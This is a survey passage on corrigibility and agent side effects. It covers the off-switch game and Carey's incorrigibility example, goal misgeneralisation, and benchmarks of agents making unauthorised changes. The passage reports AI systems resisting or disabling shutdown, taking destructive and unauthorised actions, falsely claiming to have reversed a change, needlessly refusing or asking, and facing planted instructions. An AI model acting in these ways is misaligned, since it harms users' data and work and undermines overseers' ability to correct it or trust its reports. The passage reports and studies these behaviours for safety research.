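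Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulations, including a room with vases and the video game *Freeway*. Its penalties for side effects were similar to or lower than those of other methods, such as always choosing the format that required the least effort from people or the one they were most likely to use. Using only corrections worked well when the robot could ask few questions, but someone has to watch the robot constantly to give them. The best order of formats differed between tasks.

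Caution made the robot less efficient in the vase room, where every route caused some damage. The average cost of reaching the goal was 36 for a robot that ignored vases, 54 for one given the true penalties and 63 for the one that asked for feedback. The feedback came from simulations or existing recordings, and the method assumes that people answer immediately and accurately. Researchers also chose the model's features, such as whether a cell held a vase and whether the floor had carpet, so the robot did not have to discover what kinds of things might matter.

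A question can fail even when the person answers honestly. In the earlier example from Mechergui and Sreedharan, the designer who has confused two switches would confirm that the robot should press the unsafe one. It is safer to ask which state she wants the robot to end up in, because she isn't confused about that.

### The off-switch game

People can also correct a machine by stopping it. An agent that earns reward only while it runs has a reason to prevent this, whatever its goal. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a definition of a *corrigible* system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite default incentives to resist.

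Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot tries to maximise the person's utility but doesn't know how much the action is worth to her, while being off is worth 0.

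Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2, or 7, on average. If the robot instead waits for a person who always decides correctly, she stops the action exactly when it would do harm, so waiting is worth 9 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with such a person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if the robot is highly confident that the action is good.

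People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, waiting is worth

$$0.9(1-e)(10) + 0.1\,e\,(-20) = 9 - 11e$$

This exceeds 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%. Above that rate, being switched off is no longer convincing evidence that the robot should stop. If the person errs 10% of the time and stops the robot, the chance that the action was good falls from 90% to 50%. Going ahead would then be worth −5 on average, so the robot does better to stay off. If she errs 30% of the time, the chance is still 79% after she stops it, and going ahead would be worth about +3.8, so the robot would do better to disable the switch.

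Real mistakes are not equally likely everywhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who errs mostly in close calls. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and π′ is how fast that probability rises with the action's value. The first term is what the robot gains from the person's judgement. It is large when the robot is uncertain about the action's value and the person's decisions closely follow that value. The second term is what the robot would lose if it were overruled at random, as by a power cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the child to have an off switch, because the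 car has the information to act correctly and the child doesn't.

A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but this also makes it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff. A robot that is too certain and knows the person is irrational has less reason to let her switch it off, while one that is too uncertain defers too often to be of much use.

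### When the true reward is missing

The theorem assumes that the robot reasons correctly from a correct set of possible rewards. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer makes a mistake in that set.

In his example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the system calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The risky action then seems to be worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the system takes it whatever the person says.

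The system is still uncertain about θ and still learns from the person's instructions. But nothing it could learn would make it stop, so adding a shutdown instruction does not help. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases and loses 50 points each time, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. Since the best possible outcome is worth only 2 points, she would be better off not using the system.

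This has the same cause as the zero in the first row of the question table. The robot never considers that the cell might be harmful, so it has no reason to ask about it or to stop when someone shouts.

Carey then considers a hard-coded switch that works whatever the system believes. The switch allows a strategy worth 0.9 points, which is to ask for the safe action and shut the system down if it does something else. But the faulty system will avoid the situations in which the switch works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes the system shut down even when it is working properly. A reward exactly equal to what it would have earned by continuing removes its incentive to resist at the moment of shutdown, but it will still avoid the switch beforehand if doing so brings even a tiny benefit.

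He concludes that safety should depend on something smaller than a perfect set of beliefs, such as a single verified module that implements shutdown. Uncertainty gives the system a reason to cooperate with that module, but the module is still needed.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) studies robots that infer a person's preferences from her orders. A robot whose model lacks features that matter obeys less than it should, while one with extra, irrelevant features obeys more. The paper therefore recommends including extra features when designers are unsure which ones matter. It also proposes a way to detect a faulty model. A robot that estimates the person's preferences by maximum likelihood should nearly always obey the first order, so if its estimate favors disobeying that order, its model is probably missing something and it should defer to her. Carey discusses a related proposal, in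 which the robot follows the person's orders for a while and then checks how well its model predicts her behavior. He objects that a system protected against some errors in its model remains incorrigible when the model has other errors.

### The price of obedience and the end of learning

A robot should not obey every order either. In the off-switch example, waiting for someone who errs 30% of the time is worth 5.7, compared with 7 for acting at once. *Should Robots be Obedient?* argues that a robot with a perfect model can always do better than one that obeys blindly, because it can learn what the person wants from many orders and disregard the occasional mistake. A driverless car should slow down when its owner takes over in the snow, but it should not respond the same way to every attempt to take the wheel. The robot needs a good model to tell which orders to follow, and Carey's example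 shows what happens when it gets this wrong.

The robot also defers less as it learns. The table repeats the off-switch calculation for a robot that has become more confident that the action is good.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect person | Error rate above which waiting doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
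| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that is completely certain what a person wants defers to her only if she never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this because, if the robot is right, her mistakes can only make things worse. But a robot that is certain of the wrong reward behaves the same way, and the off switch exists for that robot. They advise representing the remaining uncertainty accurately, which leaves the designer to work out how. Assistance games also usually treat the person's preferences, θ, as fixed. If preferences can change, a robot that allows for this always has something left to learn.

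Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the original game also simplifies by making the person's decision the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about her preferences in some other way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

### Misleading answers

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that even a robot with the right candidate reward functions might not defer to people, partly because learning is not always worthwhile for it. Learning is provably worthwhile for agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. But agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes can rationally avoid information because it might mislead them, and so can some agents that work with ranges of probabilities. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable, so a real agent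 should allow for the possibility that it will update wrongly. That possibility alone can make avoiding information the better choice.

Designers have good reasons to build such agents. Cautious planning over several possible rewards gives extra weight to bad outcomes. This safeguard makes the delivery robot avoid the strange cell, but a designer who uses it can't assume that the robot will always have an incentive to accept correction.

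Neth's second reason applies to perfectly Bayesian agents. In his example, an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. He believes it is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Alice approves exactly when she wants the hotel, asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 45, or 40.5, so Rob asks. But if her answer is misleading with probability ε, the expected value of asking is 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

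Rob still doesn't mind hearing what Alice thinks. With an error rate of 2%, there is a 16% chance that she wants the hotel even if she refuses it. Booking is then worth about 2.8 on average, because she would gain far more from a hotel she likes than she would lose from one she doesn't. Rob would therefore listen to her refusal and book anyway. Deferring to Alice takes more than valuing the information she gives, because Rob would also have to give up the option of ignoring her answer.

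Answers may rarely be that misleading, but Neth responds that people often misreport their preferences, even to themselves, and that for any nonzero error rate there is a degree of confidence at which Rob stops asking. A single mistake could also be irreversible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reformulates the game and shows that, in its model, the person has no incentive to lie to the robot. A misheard word or an honest error can still mislead it.

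Another reply is that Rob is right not to defer to someone who is probably mistaken. Neth grants this if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But uncertainty was supposed to remove the need to specify the reward correctly, and now somebody has to specify those beliefs correctly instead. Building an assistant that assumes people never send misleading signals wouldn't help either, since it would do badly at any task that requires an accurate picture of human psychology.

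Neth's conclusion is narrower than the title of his paper may suggest. He objects to the word "provably", because any substantial proof needs strong assumptions and so may not apply to the agents people build. He thinks the idea of teaching machines as we go along may be sound, and he doesn't claim that uncertain agents will usually resist correction.

### An assistant that learns while it helps

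For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very small settings, because the robot has to plan while uncertain about the reward, which quickly takes too much computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially by using the fact that the person has all the relevant information. Even so, most experiments involved about ten possible rewards or fewer.

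Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, raised the number of possible goals to more than 10^400. In their version of the video game *Minecraft*, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Each of the world's 1,100 positions can hold one of ten kinds of block, including air. Both players gain 1 point for each correct block placed or wrong block removed, and lose 1 point for each mistake.

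Standard reinforcement learning failed here because the assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong, so it learned that placing blocks loses points and ended up building almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building.

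AssistanceZero separates making predictions from choosing actions. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. The system uses these predictions to simulate the results of its possible actions, as the program AlphaZero does when it plans moves in chess and Go.

The system also needed a realistic simulated person to practise with. Simulated players that maximised the reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. Players trained to imitate recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly. Players that combined imitation with planning came closest to human performance.

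The table compares the resulting assistant with one that imitates an expert human helper. The first three columns of results come from simulated players and the last from real ones, who rated each assistant from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the player | Share built by the assistant | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | None | Not rated |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
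| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human helper | Not simulated | Not simulated | Not simulated | 4.0 |

In the human study, each participant built the same house five times: once for practice, then once alone and once with each of the three helpers, in random order. Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it handled corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

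This is good evidence that an assistant can infer an unfamiliar goal from what people do, and can treat a correction as information about more than the block in question. It is weaker evidence about unforeseen values, because the true goal was always an arrangement of known blocks and so was always in the assistant's hypothesis space. The assistant could move, place and break blocks but could not ask questions in words, and the game had no off switch for it to protect or disable.

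### Whether language-model agents ask

An assistant that writes text can ask any question, but its training may discourage asking. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that developers usually train language models to produce single responses that people rate highly. A clarifying question is useful because of what happens after the answer, which a rating of one response largely leaves out. In the delivery robot example, such training would count the step spent asking but not the better route that follows.

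The evidence on agents that use tools is limited and comes mainly from small models. In the simulated office built by Kovalenko and Redchych, some test tasks refer ambiguously to a contact. The instructions tell the agent to ask when it lacks information it needs. None of the trained versions learned to ask, although they partly learned to confirm irreversible actions.

Agents may learn when to ask for confirmation more easily than when to ask about an ambiguous name. The need for confirmation depends on the tool, so deleting a file calls for it whoever makes the request. But an agent can't tell that a name is ambiguous until it checks how many people the name fits. Kovalenko and Redchych cite earlier work that traces the guessing to ordinary language-model training, which teaches a model to fill in a missing detail instead of asking for it. They also cite work that trained agents on conversations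 containing clarifying questions, and they conclude that a model has to learn to ask such questions from examples. Their own results don't establish how often larger models ask.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models through assistance games. One model would play a user with a task hidden from the assistant, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that guessed wrongly would lose reward, so it would have a reason to ask first. It would also gain little by merely convincing the user it had succeeded, because the judge sees the task description. But somebody has to write that description, and the assistant would have no incentive to ask about anything the description leaves out.

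## Testing behaviour in situations nobody planned for

After choosing a reward, limiting how hard the system optimises it and deciding when the system should ask for guidance, a designer still has to check how the finished system behaves. In a test grid, a hidden performance function scores that behaviour. Elsewhere, someone has to run the system, decide what counts as a failure, and work out what a good result implies about situations outside the test.

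### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of situations, and a tester runs it in *n* independently chosen ones. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 201 clean runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. That still allows 150 failures in 10,000 uses. A single failure among the 201 runs raises the limit to about 2.3%. Lowering the limit to one failure in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 clean runs.

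Similar test runs provide less evidence than independent ones. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a test for office assistants with 201 tasks. Its designers made the tasks by varying the names and wording in 47 templates, and they treat only the templates as independent. If an agent always behaves the same way on tasks from one template, passing all 201 tasks shows only that its failure rate is at most about 6%.

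The limit also applies only to situations like those in the test. If one delivery in 10,000 crosses wet concrete and the robot always drives into it, a test of 3,000 deliveries with no failures correctly puts the failure rate below 0.1%. If builders then start repaving the campus and one delivery in ten crosses wet concrete, the same robot's failure rate rises to 10%.

More deliveries over the old paths would not have helped. Testers can hold back whole kinds of situation from training and count each kind as one test. If the robot copes with all of 30 such kinds, the same formula suggests that it fails on fewer than about 10% of kinds. But this assumes that the 30 are a random sample of the kinds the robot will meet, and testers can't sample from situations that nobody has thought of.

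### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A system can receive a correct reward throughout training and still learn to pursue something else. This happens when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but to different behaviour later. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when the system remains competent in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested it on levels where the coin was placed at random. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

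*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 generated levels, where the only reward was 1 point for getting the coin. When the coin was placed at random, the agent collected coins that happened to lie in its way and ran past the others. It got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. According to the paper, the difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

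The reward function was right in every level, including the test levels, so a reviewer who examined only the reward would have found nothing wrong. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward in training, so training did not settle which one the policy would learn. The delivery robot's data similarly fitted both values of the strange cell, but in that case the reward itself was left unsettled.

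More varied training reduces the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* varied how often the coin was placed randomly during training, and the failure became less likely as random placement became more frequent. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. This remedy depends on somebody thinking to move the coin.

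An agent can miss coins and score low because it has the wrong goal or because it is clumsy. The 2021 experiment therefore counted levels where the agent died or got stuck separately from levels where it passed the coin and reached the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a similar check. In one environment, a mouse gathers keys. The levels that reveal its goal contain at most three chests it can reach, so a mouse carrying more than three keys has probably come to value keys too highly. The results suggest that the trained policies were still skilled enough to pursue this wrong goal, which the researchers never used as a training reward.

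Language-model agents can also overgeneralise from something a user says after training. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep notes between sessions. In the first session, an agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote itself a note. In a new session, the agent received the note and a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as changing a payment.

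Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in under 1% of these episodes. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81%, depending on the kind of task, and Opus in 35% to 58%. The user's remark could have meant "for this chore" or "always", and the agents usually recorded something close to "always". Of 599 notes reviewed, 93% were judged broader than the instruction they recorded. Since the models and tasks were the same in both conditions, the notes caused this failure, and testing an agent without notes would not reveal it.

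### How benchmarks count side effects

Three benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents do more than people asked for. After the task, each benchmark checks the state of a simulated workplace or computer against rules written in advance.

SABench gives every task a list of authorised changes. A program extracts every successful change from the record of a run and counts anything outside the list as *collateral damage*, except marking an email as read while handling it. In one task, a client has sent an urgent complaint and the user asks the agent to respond. The only authorised change is a reply to that email, but four of the eleven models tested also added a comment to a related internal ticket. If a request is ambiguous, the list is empty, and the agent is instructed to ask before changing anything.

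Writing a list of this kind means deciding in advance what the user wanted, which is partly a matter of opinion. Three people judged 106 candidate changes and reached a clear majority on 78. The majority agreed with the program on 72 of those and, in the other six, accepted a change that the program had flagged.

*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents that can run commands on a computer. One hidden program checks whether the agent did the task, and another checks whether it caused a particular kind of harm. The paper calls it *harmful success* when the agent does both. In one example, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and works cleanly when run several times. The agent avoids adding the text twice by emptying the second file, which the user never asked it to touch.

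*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) imitates Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, document and storage services. It has 20 ordinary tasks, scored from 0 to 1, and 24 safety tasks, scored from −1 to 1. Doing nothing scores 0, a harmful irreversible action scores below 0, and completing the task safely can score up to 1. Some safety tasks have misleading instructions planted in a document or an email, so the results reflect resistance to manipulation as well as conduct on harmless requests.

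### How often agents go too far

The eleven models tested on SABench included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Across all eleven, agents met the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes had effects visible outside the organisation, such as a message to a customer. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met almost the same share of goals, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4.

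Most of the difficulty came from ambiguous requests. Agents changed something before asking in 38.8% of those runs, compared with an 8.4% rate of unauthorised changes elsewhere. These runs raise the paper's headline figure, that 12.8% of successful runs caused collateral damage, because an ambiguous task has no goal conditions and every run on it counts as successful. On the 156 clear tasks alone, the figure is 4.1%.

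Chen and colleagues report much higher rates for coding agents, on 150 tasks.

| Model | Task done | Done with the harm | Done without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

The researchers took 200 ordinary tasks and had a language model reword them to be vaguer or to leave more to the agent. It tried up to five versions of each, until a weaker agent completed the task and also caused harm. From 1,046 tasks found this way, the researchers kept the 150 that AI judges rated highest. Because of this selection, the results don't estimate how often coding agents cause harm in ordinary work, but they are evidence that stronger models still cause harm on tasks where a weaker one did. Human reviewers judged 84%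 of a sample of 25 final tasks valid, so some of the recorded harms are disputable. However, each test covers only one kind of harm, so other harms would go unrecorded.

Li and colleagues tested six models in simulated offices. The table shows the results when the agents had guides to each service and a page of general rules, and ran on OpenClaw, a program that connects a model to its tools.

| Model | Ordinary tasks done | Unsafe actions in safety tasks | Safety tasks done safely |
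|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% |

Each model attempted each task five times, but there were only 24 safety tasks, so the uncertainty is large. The 95% range for unsafe actions is 0% to 15% for GPT-5.4 and 8% to 40% for Opus. After Li and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no difference between any two models remained significant. Their results don't support ranking the models, but they show that a model can complete more tasks without completing them more safely.

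### Caution that gets in the way

A low rate of unsafe actions means little by itself, because an agent that never acts causes no side effects. Without the guides and rules, the six models in Li and colleagues' tests took unsafe actions in at most 4% of safety runs on OpenClaw, but they also completed at most 8% of ordinary tasks. Even with the guides and rules, GPT-5.4's rate was low partly because it refused needlessly. It declined to continue in 39 runs after the simulated service warned that authentication was disabled, but it carried on after the same warning when connected to its tools through another program.

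SABench counts a needless question when an agent given a clear request changes nothing, fails the task and ends with a question. This happened in 2.6% of runs with clear requests for Gemini 3 Flash and 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that made the fewest unauthorised changes.

The same study measured the drawbacks of more caution by instructing three models to stop and ask before making any change visible to outsiders or any change to something the user had not named. The comparison covered 115 of the tasks, including all the ambiguous ones.

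| Model | Unauthorised changes | With the rule | Goals met | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 5.2% | 95.7% | 79.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% | 12.2% | 93.9% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% | 7.0% | 97.4% | 84.3% |

The loss would be smaller in practice, because the test ends at the agent's first question, while a real user could answer it and let the agent finish the job. The time the user would lose depends on how many questions the agent asks, which the test does not measure.

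Chen and colleagues do not score refusal separately. A refusal would count as a failed task, so needless refusals can't exceed the 4.9% of runs that failed. But if an agent stops without submitting its work, it gets an automatic message to continue and use its best judgement. An agent that asked about the second file would get no answer, which may explain some of the recorded harm.

### Failures that users report

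Benchmarks contain only the situations their designers thought of, but reports from users can reveal others. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 issues from the public GitHub pages of 13 coding tools and models. Three language models voted on which issues described safety problems, leaving 789. Three people, including the first author, then read these and confirmed 547.

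Of the 547 incidents, 326 (60%) received a severity rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. A 4 means severe damage that takes extensive work to repair, and a 5 means immediate, irreversible harm. Data loss occurred in 170 incidents and a security breach in 101.

The most common problem, with 221 reports, was an agent breaking an explicit instruction. One developer told an agent to add new code without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, the system failed to start, and the agent then falsely claimed to have reversed the change. In another 134 reports, agents took destructive actions, such as deleting 3,421 lines of working code. In a case involving a value nobody had specified, an agent set up an oversized database for a small dataset. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for work that should have cost about $30.

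These figures cover only reported failures, and severe failures probably make up a smaller share of all failures. If agents caused 100 critical failures and 900 mild ones, and users reported half of the critical ones but only 5% of the mild ones, there would be 50 critical reports and 45 mild ones. About 53% of reports would be critical, compared with 10% of failures. The figures also leave out harm that nobody noticed. Sessions that went well weren't counted, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the 547 incidents. Al Hasan and Biswas also excluded six agent frameworks because the frameworks' pages mostly described problems with the surrounding software, so the sample is a poor guide to how often tools are at fault.

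The reports show that failures of this kind happen in ordinary work, and developers have begun to treat them as a reason to withhold a system. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests.

### Tracing a side effect to its cause

None of these results shows that a faulty learned reward caused the damage. Developers train such agents with several kinds of feedback, then add instructions, tools and memory. When a coding agent empties a file, the cause may be a reward model that did not penalise such losses, the agent's lack of skill, or a badly worded instruction.

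Li and colleagues found effects of this last kind by switching the guides and the general rules on and off separately. The guides helped agents do more but also made them act unsafely more often, and the rules counteracted that increase. With guides alone, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite acted unsafely in 18% of safety runs on OpenClaw and 48% on Google's own program, Gemini CLI. The researchers traced the gap to Gemini CLI's design, which lets actions through when a safety check fails. The rules could also backfire. After one rule told agents to reject planted instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mistook a genuine legal notice not to amend some contracts yet for a planted instruction and changed all five contracts.

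A comparison that separates the causes would change one of them at a time. For the emptied file, it could go as follows.

1. Add "leave the second file unchanged" to the request. If the agent then does the task without damage, it had the skill. If it still empties the file, it may lack the skill or may simply be ignoring the instruction, as in many of the reports to GitHub.
2. Repeat the original request with different general instructions, tools and memory, keeping the model fixed. A large change in the rate of damage points to whatever changed.
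3. Give the reward model two records of the same work that differ only in whether the second file survives. Equal scores mean that the learned reward leaves the file out. If the intact file scores higher and the agent empties it anyway, the fault lies in what the policy learned from the reward.
4. Train two copies of the same starting model on the same number of comparisons. For one copy, the judges see only the finished file. For the other, they see every file that changed. Then test both copies on kinds of task that neither has met.

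The last step measures directly how much the feedback contributes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of side effects from 15% to 10%, it needs roughly 700 independent test runs of each copy.

Plaut (2026) ran a small version of this comparison in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. Plaut trained copies of each of four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to prefer safer records of work, more helpful ones, or both. Every copy had the same tools, tasks and training method. Half of the 144 tasks were for training and half for testing. One AI model graded the training data and another graded the results, to keep the models from merely learning one grader's quirks.

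Training for safety made the agents much safer. Plaut then trained the safer copies for helpfulness and calculated how much of the gain survived:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{safety after both} - \text{safety after helpfulness only}}{\text{safety after safety only} - \text{safety after helpfulness only}}$$

He found that, on average, 84% of the gain from safety training survived when agents were also trained to be helpful. For example, if agents scored 1 for safety after helpfulness training alone and 2 after safety training alone, they would score 1.84 after both. Across all the training combinations, safer agents were also less helpful. Training on both goals at once did not remove this trade-off, even though the data included agents that did well on both, for instance by gathering information and then offering the user clear options.

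The experiment is good evidence that the choice of feedback changes how often an agent causes harm, even when its instructions and tools stay the same. It doesn't isolate errors in a reward model, because the training method adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons. It also used much smaller models than those in the benchmarks, and AI graders instead of people. Repeating it on a commercial agent would require access to the developer's training data and methods.

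### A checklist for reviewers

- Ask which kinds of situation the developers kept out of training, and who chose them. Count kinds as well as runs, and apply the 3/*n* limit to the smaller number. For the delivery robot, one strange surface tested a thousand times is still one kind.
- Compare the full state of the environment before and after each task, including files, messages and permissions that the task had no reason to touch. Look at intermediate states too, since an agent can loosen a permission and restore it before the end.
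- Check that the system logs its uncertainty about the reward at every step, then read the log for the runs that went wrong. High uncertainty before a failure means that the system had a warning and its decision rule ignored it. Low uncertainty means that the estimate itself missed the danger, as it would for the flowerpot behind the wall.
- Record the share of cases in which the agent asked, separately for requests that needed a question and requests that didn't. In SABench, agents asked a suitable question in 57% of ambiguous runs.
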